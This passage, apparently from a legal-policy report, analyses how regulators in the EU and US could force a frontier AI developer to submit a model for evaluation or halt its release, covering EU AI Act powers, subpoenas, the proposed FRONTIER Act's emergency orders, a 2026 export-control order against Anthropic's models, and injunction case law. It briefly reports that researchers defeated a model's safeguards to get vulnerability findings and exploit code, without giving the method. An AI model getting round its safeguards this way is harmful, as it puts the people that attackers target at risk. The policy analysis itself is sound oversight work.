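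The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies what the developer must provide and by when. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to demand the source code, the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, such as a cap on the number of queries. The developer may also have to switch off logging of what the testers do, because it could otherwise learn which dangers they were looking for and adjust the model before they finished.

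Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as refusing documents. Article 92 does not authorise the Commission to seize the weights. D could ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but would have to comply in the meantime unless a court suspended the decision.

D's best argument is that the Act doesn't yet cover its model, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission would reply that the duty to notify can begin before release, and that its implementing regulation provides for urgent measures to keep a model off the market. The second point is weak because an implementing regulation can't extend the Act it implements. D's announcement of a release date would help the Commission more, since a finished product awaiting launch is hard to describe as a prototype.

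Even with immediate access, the European Commission might not get results in ten days. Only 40 of the 140 staff at its AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing models in September.

### Inspections

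Unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and services, the original AI Act gave the Commission no direct power to interview or inspect model providers (Orrick, 2024). Article 75a has since added inspections, but only for AI systems. It covers systems that a company builds on its own model, so it would apply to D if D sold a chatbot in Europe, but probably not if D only published weights.

Inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Under Article 75c, the Commission can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that defies an inspection or a request made by decision. For a company with annual turnover of €50 billion, that is almost €7 million a day. These powers are of limited use against an American developer that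 keeps its engineers and records in California, since inspectors can only enter premises in the EU.

Obstructing an inspection can lead to a separate case. In December 2025 the Commission made an unannounced visit to the online retailer Temu in Ireland under its rules on foreign subsidies. According to Sorainen (2026), it took until July 2026, about seven months, to reach even a preliminary view that Temu had failed to comply with several requests for documents and information.

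Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to retain data and documents. An enforcer should issue this order early, because it puts little burden on the company and makes deleting the material later a violation in itself.

### Subpoenas

In the United States, an agency can demand documents or testimony by administrative subpoena only if Congress has given it that power. As with other agency orders, a developer that ignores a subpoena usually risks contempt only after a court has ordered it to comply.

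Courts rarely refuse to enforce these subpoenas. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand not too indefinite, and the information reasonably relevant. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), a shoe manufacturer argued that the law did not cover the plants in question, and the Court enforced the Labor Department's subpoena before that dispute was settled. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning against a developer that denies being covered but withholds the records that would show whether it is.

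The drawback is delay. Elon Musk failed to appear for testimony in a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation in September 2023. The agency went to court, he missed another date, and he testified in October 2024. The judge then declined to sanction him, partly because he had testified. A court can move faster in an emergency, but D needs only ten days. Some agencies can threaten daily fines without first going to court, and in 2016 the start-up comma.ai cancelled a driver-assistance product after receiving a demand backed by such a threat.

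### Employees and business customers

An employee can give the regulator documents the company has refused to hand over, as the Volkswagen employee did with information about the emissions devices. The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing a model's most serious risks. A developer can't lawfully threaten employees to prevent such reports, and retaliation can bring a separate claim against it.

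American trade-secret law may not protect an employee who sends the government a developer's test results when testing is voluntary. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the developer has only declined a voluntary evaluation, the employee may have no violation to report.

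Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office. They must give reasons and enough information for the office to assess the alleged breach, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. These companies may have early access to the model or a contract showing its launch date.

### What a regulator may infer from silence

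A developer's silence is most useful as evidence when the regulator can show that a particular document exists. Suppose a developer told investors that it had tested its model for cyberattack skills, then ignored a demand for the results. The regulator could reasonably infer that the results were unfavourable, unless the developer had another credible reason for withholding them or had never tested the model. If the regulator had instead asked for "all safety information", the developer's silence would support no particular conclusion.

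American agencies can draw such inferences without first winning in court. In 1972 a federal appeals court held that the labor board could draw one against a company that had defied a subpoena, even though nobody had asked a court to enforce it. Courts can go further once a company disobeys a court order. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to treat jurisdiction over foreign insurers as established because they had refused to produce documents about it.

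Legislators can also specify in law what happens when a company withholds information. The EU's foreign-subsidies regulation lets the Commission decide such a case on the facts available, and the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. The AI Act has no similar clause for model providers.

A presumption of non-compliance is fairest where the developer alone has the evidence, has received a clear demand, and can easily rebut the presumption. Disputes over whether the law covers a model fit these conditions well. If a regulator has evidence of a very large training run and the developer won't state how much computation it used, the law could presume that the run exceeded the threshold for coverage. The developer could rebut this with its computing records. The law could also presume that a model is untested if the developer produces no tests. Presuming that the model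 is dangerous is harder to justify, because developers can have other reasons for refusing. Staying out of voluntary talks should not trigger any presumption, since the developer had no duty to attend.

### Building the enforcement record

Before asking for a fine or a court order, the enforcer needs a record of what it demanded and what it received. D's lawyers will probably see much of this record. In EU proceedings, they receive every document cited in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed.

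| Entry | What to keep | What D might otherwise argue |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Legal basis, numbered items, date sent, proof of delivery | It never received the demand, or the demand was vague |
| Deadline | The date, the reasons for it, any extension | It had too little time |
| Reply | Date received, items supplied, items missing | It cooperated fully |
| Secrecy claims | The documents concerned and D's reasons | It could not lawfully disclose them |
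| Planned release | Dated announcements, customer contracts, launch instructions | No release was imminent |

The implementing regulation already settles several of these points. Time limits start to run on the next working day, and a company must request any extension, with reasons, before the deadline. A digital file counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. An unusable file does not count, but the sender gets a chance to fix it. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can require the company to justify each claim of secrecy and may treat an unsupported claim as invalid. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

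Partial compliance leaves the enforcer with a weaker record than silence does. If the developer sends nothing, the enforcer needs to prove only that it made a demand and that the deadline passed. Suppose instead that the developer sends 60,000 pages on the last day and gives the testers access to a version of the model with a strict safety filter. Article 101 of the EU AI Act also allows fines for incomplete information, but the Commission would have to work out what was missing from files it had never seen. The developer could say that any omission was an honest mistake, and a judge may be slow to punish a company that appears to be trying.

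The enforcer can make this tactic harder by first demanding a signed list of every safety evaluation of the model, with the date, the version tested and who ran it. D could hardly call such a short list a burden. The enforcer can then ask for each set of results by name and send a dated notice for each one that doesn't arrive. If an employee later reveals a test that D left off the list, the enforcer can prove, without reading the 60,000 pages, that D's answer was incomplete.

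## Stopping a release by administrative order

With ten days until Developer D's release, the quickest way to stop it is an order from an agency that already has the power to issue one. The order binds D as soon as an official delivers it, and the agency doesn't have to wait for a judge to review the file or for D's lawyers to reply. But D loses protections that it would have in a lawsuit. The agency that gathered the evidence also decides whether it is good enough, and if the agency is wrong, D's product stays off the market until somebody corrects the mistake. Legislatures that allow such orders therefore tend to limit how long they last and guarantee a hearing soon afterwards.

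### The emergency order, day by day

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would create provisional and final emergency orders. Under the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce would have to start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk.

Before issuing the order, the Secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum period, so two days might be enough. The Secretary can skip this step by determining in writing that the risk is too imminent to allow it. The developer then receives that determination with the order and, promptly afterwards, a chance to fix the problem.

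The order must name the model, describe the restrictions and give a timeline for complying. If the developer could take corrective action to remove the risk, the order must describe that action, but the Secretary can suspend a model without knowing of one.

| Days after delivery | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
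| 40 | Latest date for a decision, if the developer applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| About 135 | A final order issued just before day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can reduce the maximum length of the provisional order by applying for the hearing early. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the application, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision if it has not ended already. If D applied on the first day, the order could last at most about 37 days, rather than the full 45 days possible if D waited until the tenth.

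Delay by the Secretary also helps the developer. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is still in effect and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the case. If the Secretary had not reached a decision by day 45, the provisional order would expire and the Secretary could no longer issue a final one. The bill bars a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different, so D could release its model on day 46.

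A final order lasts 90 days and requires a full written finding. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, so a model could in principle stay suspended for years, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed.

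Courts have almost no role in the first 45 days. Until there is a final order, no court can review or pause the provisional one, except to hear a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

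If a provisional order lapses and no final order follows, apparently no court can ever consider whether the evidence supported it. A Secretary could therefore use a provisional order to keep a model off the market for six weeks without a judge examining the reasons.

### Who has to obey

D couldn't escape the order by selling the model or transferring it to a sister company. The order binds D, its affiliates, and anyone who takes over their business or rights. It also binds anyone who knows about the order and acts with them in the prohibited activity. A cloud company that kept hosting the model for D after receiving a copy of the order would probably be violating it, but a stranger who had downloaded the weights earlier and ran them independently probably would not.

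The order covers modified versions of the suspended model too, unless it says otherwise. Without that rule, D could fine-tune the model slightly, rename it and release it. The order also covers any model developed after delivery that D trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This rule targets distillation, in which developers use one model's answers to train another that behaves much like it. A distilled model that D finished before delivery would fall outside the rule, but the Secretary could add it to the order by name. There would be disputes about how much training counts as a substantial part.

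The Secretary can limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access. In D's case, the order could forbid publishing the weights but allow a hosted service with specified safeguards, which would be easier to defend at a hearing than a complete ban.

### Section 8 and the ten-day deadline

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and, on day 0, D announces that it will release a new model on day 10. The Secretary has worrying test results from D's previous model. On day 2, the Secretary notifies D of a planned order and offers to drop it if D agrees to an independent evaluation within 48 hours. D refuses, and the Secretary delivers a provisional order on day 4. D's deadline to request a hearing falls after the planned release date, and the order can last until day 49.

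So ten days is long enough if D obeys and the Secretary has the evidence. Getting the evidence is harder, since refusal alone would probably not justify even a provisional order. The bill requires an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but a developer that refuses to retain an IVO removes that source of warnings.

The sequence would have to change if D planned to publish its weights, because D could do that within minutes of receiving the notice, before any order applied to it. The Secretary would have a strong reason to skip the notice, but the bill allows this only when the catastrophic risk is too imminent for notice. D would point out that it had announced the release ten days ahead, which left plenty of time to give notice. The Secretary's best answer is that notice would let D bring the release forward, making the risk immediate.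 The written determination should explain this in detail, because D will attack it at the hearing.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that advocates independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. For developers that refuse evaluation, the obvious addition would be a power to suspend the release until the evaluation takes place, without having to find that the release is dangerous.

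A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, but only for systems that a company already offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill therefore wouldn't let the department stop a release. It would be more useful afterward, because it would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

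### How a US order took two models offline

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company had not refused testing. It had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute in the weeks before the launch, and testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

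Amazon researchers then found a way around them. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the government learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's statement mentioned no such request and said that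 the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, as a letter from the Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Commerce had used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The department normally controls exports by publishing rules that apply to everyone, but an is-informed letter confidentially notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors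 and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. The letter was not formally a ban, because Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the company couldn't lawfully serve a foreign user until it had one.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered a Canadian working in Ohio as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off that evening for everyone, including Americans.

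The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could have kept some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness from working on it.

### Eighteen days

While the models were offline, Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on other systems. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. Government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

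Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. According to Bove, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

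Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane noted, the letter included no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

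Anthropic separately promised the government wider access to its most capable models before release, and staff to help test them. No statute required this, but Anthropic had strong reasons to volunteer because it had just lost its two best models for 18 days.

The case is good evidence of how fast an order can work against a hosted model, since the models were offline within hours of the letter, three days after launch. But Anthropic obeyed while saying that the government was wrong, so enforcers can learn little from the case about refusal. If Anthropic had kept serving foreign users, the government would have had to rely on the criminal penalties in export law and defend a new reading of that law in court.

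### Disputes over the legal basis and the motive

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Commerce relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

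The main weakness is that people who used Fable never received it. They sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back, while the weights stayed on the servers. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

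The government might argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer because a foreign laboratory can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that computers run, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face and suggested that the government could instead treat a dangerous answer from the model as controlled technology. But the letter named the models rather than particular answers.

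A further problem is that the military-intelligence regulation covers a defined set of countries, but Commerce used it to control access by every foreign national. The department would have had a stronger case if it had restricted only the weights, though that would have left the public service running.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about most of this on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted. By late July, one signatory, Jay Obernolte, was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, and another, Ted Lieu, was sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act.

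Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which made most of the company's request moot.

Some also questioned the government's motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. However, the warning came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to want its product shut down. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Because this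 was a request rather than an order, it only partly answers the charge of unequal treatment. Whether such treatment amounts to unlawful retaliation is a constitutional question.

The FRONTIER Act would not clearly prevent a repeat. An order based on imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable if it bypassed section 8. But Commerce could say that it was acting over the diversion of technology to foreign intelligence services, and that export law still allowed the order. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which would be hard if the order came in a confidential letter with few details.

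### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union put its equivalent power in the AI Act itself. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures from a provider where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, or to take measures to reduce a risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine.

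The Commission can ask for risk-reduction measures only if it has evaluated the model under Article 92 and the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. D could block these measures by refusing access to the model. Oddly, the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall contains no such condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could ask for the model's removal without evaluating it first.

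A court would probably be uneasy with that result. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and D would say that the Commission can't justify the most drastic measure with less evidence than a milder one needs. The Commission would answer that D had made the milder one impossible. It could strengthen this argument by asking only for a restriction on release until D allowed the evaluation.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The status of Anthropic's commitments in June was much less certain, since Commerce alone would decide whether the company had kept them.

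The authority can skip the dialogue, but it must normally hear the company before acting. Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections, which include at least ten working days to comment. D's ten calendar days would end before that period does. In urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards, and D's announced release date would be the main evidence of urgency.

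There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 93 since the power took effect in August 2026. In November it was still asking questions.

### Pesticides: orders without proof of danger

American pesticide law provides the kind of order that section 8 lacks. A company can't lawfully sell most pesticides until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered them. Section 13(a) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act allows the agency to issue a "stop sale, use, or removal" order when an inspection or test gives it reason to believe that a product violates the Act. Selling an unregistered pesticide is a violation, so the EPA doesn't have to show that the product would hurt anyone. The agency can issue the order to anyone who owns, controls or has custody of the product, and recipients may then sell, use or move the product only as the order allows.

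In 2020 the EPA sent such orders to Amazon and eBay, partly over products sold with unauthorised claims that they killed the coronavirus. The Justice Department sued eBay in 2023, alleging that it had kept distributing products covered by the order. A judge dismissed the case the next year, largely because federal law shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The EPA had issued the order easily, but enforcing it against eBay depended on a court.

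The same Act lets the agency suspend a registration if the company does not supply safety data. In 2013 the EPA told AMVAC, the only maker of the weedkiller DCPA, to submit more than 20 studies by January 2016, including one on harm to the thyroid in developing young. AMVAC sent some inadequate studies and did not send others. In April 2022 the agency announced that it intended to suspend the registration, and four months later AMVAC delivered the thyroid study. The suspension took effect in August 2023 because other data were still missing, and the EPA lifted it that November after AMVAC sent them. In August 2024 the agency, which now had the thyroid results, issued an emergency order stopping all use of DCPA, its first such order in almost 40 years.

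By threatening suspension in the DCPA case, the EPA obtained a study that was more than six years overdue. At a hearing on this kind of suspension, the company can contest little except whether it did what the agency asked, so the agency doesn't have to prove a danger that only the missing data could reveal. AI legislation could copy this directly by letting the regulator suspend the release of a model whose developer has missed an evaluation deadline. The delay in the DCPA case is a warning, though, because the product stayed on sale throughout.

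### Uber and the California testing permit

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. The permit cost $150 and twenty companies had one, but Uber declined to apply.

Uber justified its refusal by arguing that the law did not cover its cars. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. Uber said that its cars needed an employee behind the wheel, ready to take over, so they were no more autonomous than ordinary cars with driver-assistance features. The Department of Motor Vehicles replied in a letter on the first day that the cars had autonomous technology and that testing them without a permit was illegal. It told Uber to stop and threatened to seek an injunction, but Uber kept the cars on the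 road.

On 21 December the department revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, so it never needed the injunction. It said it had issued the registrations improperly because the cars weren't marked as test vehicles. No car can use California's roads without a registration, so Uber could no longer run the cars there even if they weren't "autonomous". Uber stopped that day. It sent the cars by truck to Arizona, whose governor had invited it, and obtained a California permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

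California won within a week because Uber depended on a second permission that the department could revoke. Developer D depends on no comparable permission, since it needs no federal registration to run a model on its own servers or to upload weights. Congress could create such a registration, and a regulator could then revoke it if a developer refused evaluation. The regulator would not first have to settle a long argument over definitions. But a company stopped in one state can move its tests to another that welcomes them, as Uber did with Arizona.

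### Error, favouritism and secrecy

When an emergency order goes wrong, the most likely cause is error. In June, Commerce acted on one report within three days of a model's launch. By Anthropic's account, the model had been offered to hundreds of millions of people and was no more dangerous in the relevant respect than several others on the market. Everyone lost access, including security teams that used it to find and repair weaknesses. Section 8 would have worked better, because Anthropic would have seen all the information behind the order and could have raised the comparison with other models at a hearing within weeks.

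The bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order, and its hearing is less independent than a trial because the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. A short order based on thin evidence is still easier to defend for an open-weight release than for a hosted one, because the developer loses some weeks of sales if the order is mistaken, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are published.

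Protection against political misuse is weaker. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee who also appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security. Under section 8, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. Section 8 also does not require the government to treat similar models alike. A developer could argue that selective treatment was arbitrary, but only when challenging a final order. By then, the first order might have spoiled its launch or driven its customers to a competitor.

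Shortly before the June order, Amodei argued that government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favouritism. Section 8 requires no outside assessment before a provisional order. Requiring one would guard against a Secretary acting on a grudge, but a developer could then block the order by refusing to be assessed. A better rule would require the assessment unless the developer had prevented it.

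The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists reports to Congress among the safeguards. Lawmakers would receive each order within three days, and it may include a classified annex. This is much better than what happened in June, when the public first read the Commerce letter because Bloomberg obtained it. But customers and rival developers would still depend on the company to tell them what had happened during the first 45 days.

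Congress could reduce all three dangers by letting the Washington court hear a challenge to a provisional order within a week or so. Filing the challenge would not pause the order, so the government could still stop the release immediately. But it would have to show a judge its evidence while the model was still off the market, and a Secretary with little evidence would have to consider that before signing the order.

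## Asking a court to stop the release

An agency has to sue if it can't issue a binding order or if the developer ignores one. A judge then examines the government's evidence before Developer D has to change its plans. This protects D against a mistaken or spiteful official, but it takes up some of the ten days. Most federal agencies also need the Justice Department to bring the case, so the regulator has to convince the department's lawyers first.

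### Three stages of a lawsuit

The government would normally ask for a temporary restraining order first, then a preliminary injunction, and finally a permanent one. The Supreme Court set out the test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The party asking for the injunction must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that a court can't put right later, for example by awarding money. The lower courts had accepted a possibility of such harm, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough.

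| Order | What the government must show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Much the same four things, on whatever evidence it can gather in a few days | Up to 14 days, which the judge can normally extend once |
| Preliminary injunction | The four parts of the *Winter* test, after notice and usually a hearing | Until the case ends |
| Permanent injunction | A proven violation, irreparable harm that money can't repair, and a favourable balance of hardships and public interest | Until the court lifts it |

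A judge can issue a restraining order without first notifying D. To get such an order, the government must submit sworn statements showing that irreparable harm would occur before D could be heard, and its lawyers must explain why they gave no notice. Unlike a private plaintiff, the federal government does not have to deposit money to compensate D if the order wrongly stops the launch, so D would have no such fund to claim against.

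### Unlawful does not mean enjoined

Even if Congress has banned the release of unevaluated models, a judge who agrees that D is about to break the law may refuse to stop the release. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), a Washington department store had made thousands of sales above the wartime price limits. The price-control statute provided that once a violation was proved, an injunction or "other order shall be granted". The store had acted in good faith and was correcting its mistakes, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge could decline to issue an injunction despite the word "shall". Courts had exercised this discretion for centuries, and the justices wanted a clearer sign that Congress meant to abolish it.

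*Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) is closer to D's situation because it concerned a missing permit. The Navy was dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training, without the permit that water-pollution law required. The trial judge ordered it to apply for one but let the training continue, having found no damage to the water. The Supreme Court held that the judge could do this because the law's purpose was clean water and the permit was a means to it. D would similarly argue that the purpose of the AI requirements is safety and that evaluation is a means to it.

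The government would cite *TVA v. Hill* (1978). A nearly finished dam, on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, would have destroyed the known habitat of a small endangered fish. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction against completing the dam because the Endangered Species Act forbade federal agencies to destroy such habitat and no other remedy would have prevented the violation.

D and the government therefore disagree about what a late remedy could still achieve. The Navy could get its permit while the training went on, and the water would be no worse. But if the statute requires an evaluation before release, no later remedy can meet that requirement once a court lets the release go ahead. This argument is strong for open weights, since publishing them can't be undone, but weaker for a hosted model, which D could withdraw for testing a week later.

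### Starbucks v. McKinney

Government agencies used to get injunctions more easily than other plaintiffs. Many lower courts excused them from proving irreparable harm when a statute expressly allowed injunctions, reasoning that Congress had already decided that violations harm the public. In food and drug cases, judges have usually asked only whether the defendant broke the law and was likely to do so again.

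*Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) cast doubt on this. Starbucks had fired seven workers who were organising a union at a Memphis store, and the National Labor Relations Board asked a court to reinstate them while it heard the case. The statute allowed any temporary relief the court considered "just and proper". The lower courts had asked whether there was reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, and had largely deferred to the board's view. The Supreme Court held that judges must apply the ordinary four-part test to an agency unless Congress clearly commands otherwise, and that the phrase "just and proper" did not meet that standard. It also rejected deference to the board's preliminary view.

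The drug statute lets courts restrain violations "for cause shown", which is hardly clearer than "just and proper". The FDA can argue that *Starbucks* concerned preliminary relief under a different law, and that decades of drug cases still stand. A new AI regulator would have no such cases and would have to find the exemption in its own statute.

### Proving harm without test results

The government should easily meet the first part of the *Winter* test when a developer openly refuses to comply. D has declined the evaluation in writing and announced a release date, so the government will probably win if the statute bans release without evaluation. The public-interest part should also favour the government, because the Supreme Court held in a 2001 case about a cannabis club that judges may not override a policy choice Congress has made in a statute. Irreparable harm is the difficult part,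 because the government has to show that such harm is likely but has no results from the evaluation D refused.

*Amoco v. Village of Gambell* (1987) suggests that the lack of an evaluation would not itself count as the harm. An appeals court had presumed irreparable damage because the Interior Department leased oil tracts off Alaska without properly assessing the effect on native villages' hunting and fishing. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption, saying that environmental damage is often irreparable but that the plaintiffs still had to show it was likely.

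*Winter* itself gives the government a better argument. One reason the plaintiffs lost was that the Navy had trained in the same waters for 40 years. The Court contrasted this with "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment", where the absence of a study is part of the harm. A model more capable than any before it fits that description well, and a judge could treat it differently from a model that matches several already on sale. But the passage is an aside, and D's lawyers would point out that the Court never said unknown effects alone were enough for an injunction.

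In practice, the government can collect other evidence, much of which may come from the developer. Florida tried this in September 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. The motion cited the July intrusion at Hugging Face and quoted warnings from people at OpenAI, including board member Paul Christiano, who had spoken of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

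The motion also has weaknesses that a federal enforcer could avoid. Florida sued under consumer-protection and negligence law, so it has to show how those laws cover training a model, and the provision it cites allows injunctions only within the state. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models the Friday before, which makes immediate harm harder to prove, although a judge can still enjoin a company that is free to resume. OpenAI also tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back. The Wall Street Journal's *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the motion in October but did not report a ruling.

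Eight other states have since sued OpenAI in their own courts. They want it barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Such a court order would work like a law requiring approval, with the burden of proof on the developer, although no legislature has passed such a law. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reported that one complaint includes "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in the irreparable harm it alleges. A judge would want evidence connecting that threat to a particular model.

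Developers can prove their own losses much more easily. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, it argued that business partners were already rethinking their contracts, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The judge heard the case on 24 March 2026 and granted a preliminary injunction two days later, so courts can move as fast as D's case requires. But D would be able to show the judge cancelled orders and how much revenue it was losing each day, and the judge would have to weigh those losses against a danger that nobody has been able to measure.

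### The injunction clauses of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8(m)(2) of the FRONTIER Act is about as clear a command as *Starbucks* could require. If the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an emergency order, or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction or other order requiring compliance. The government doesn't have to prove irreparable harm or that other remedies are inadequate.

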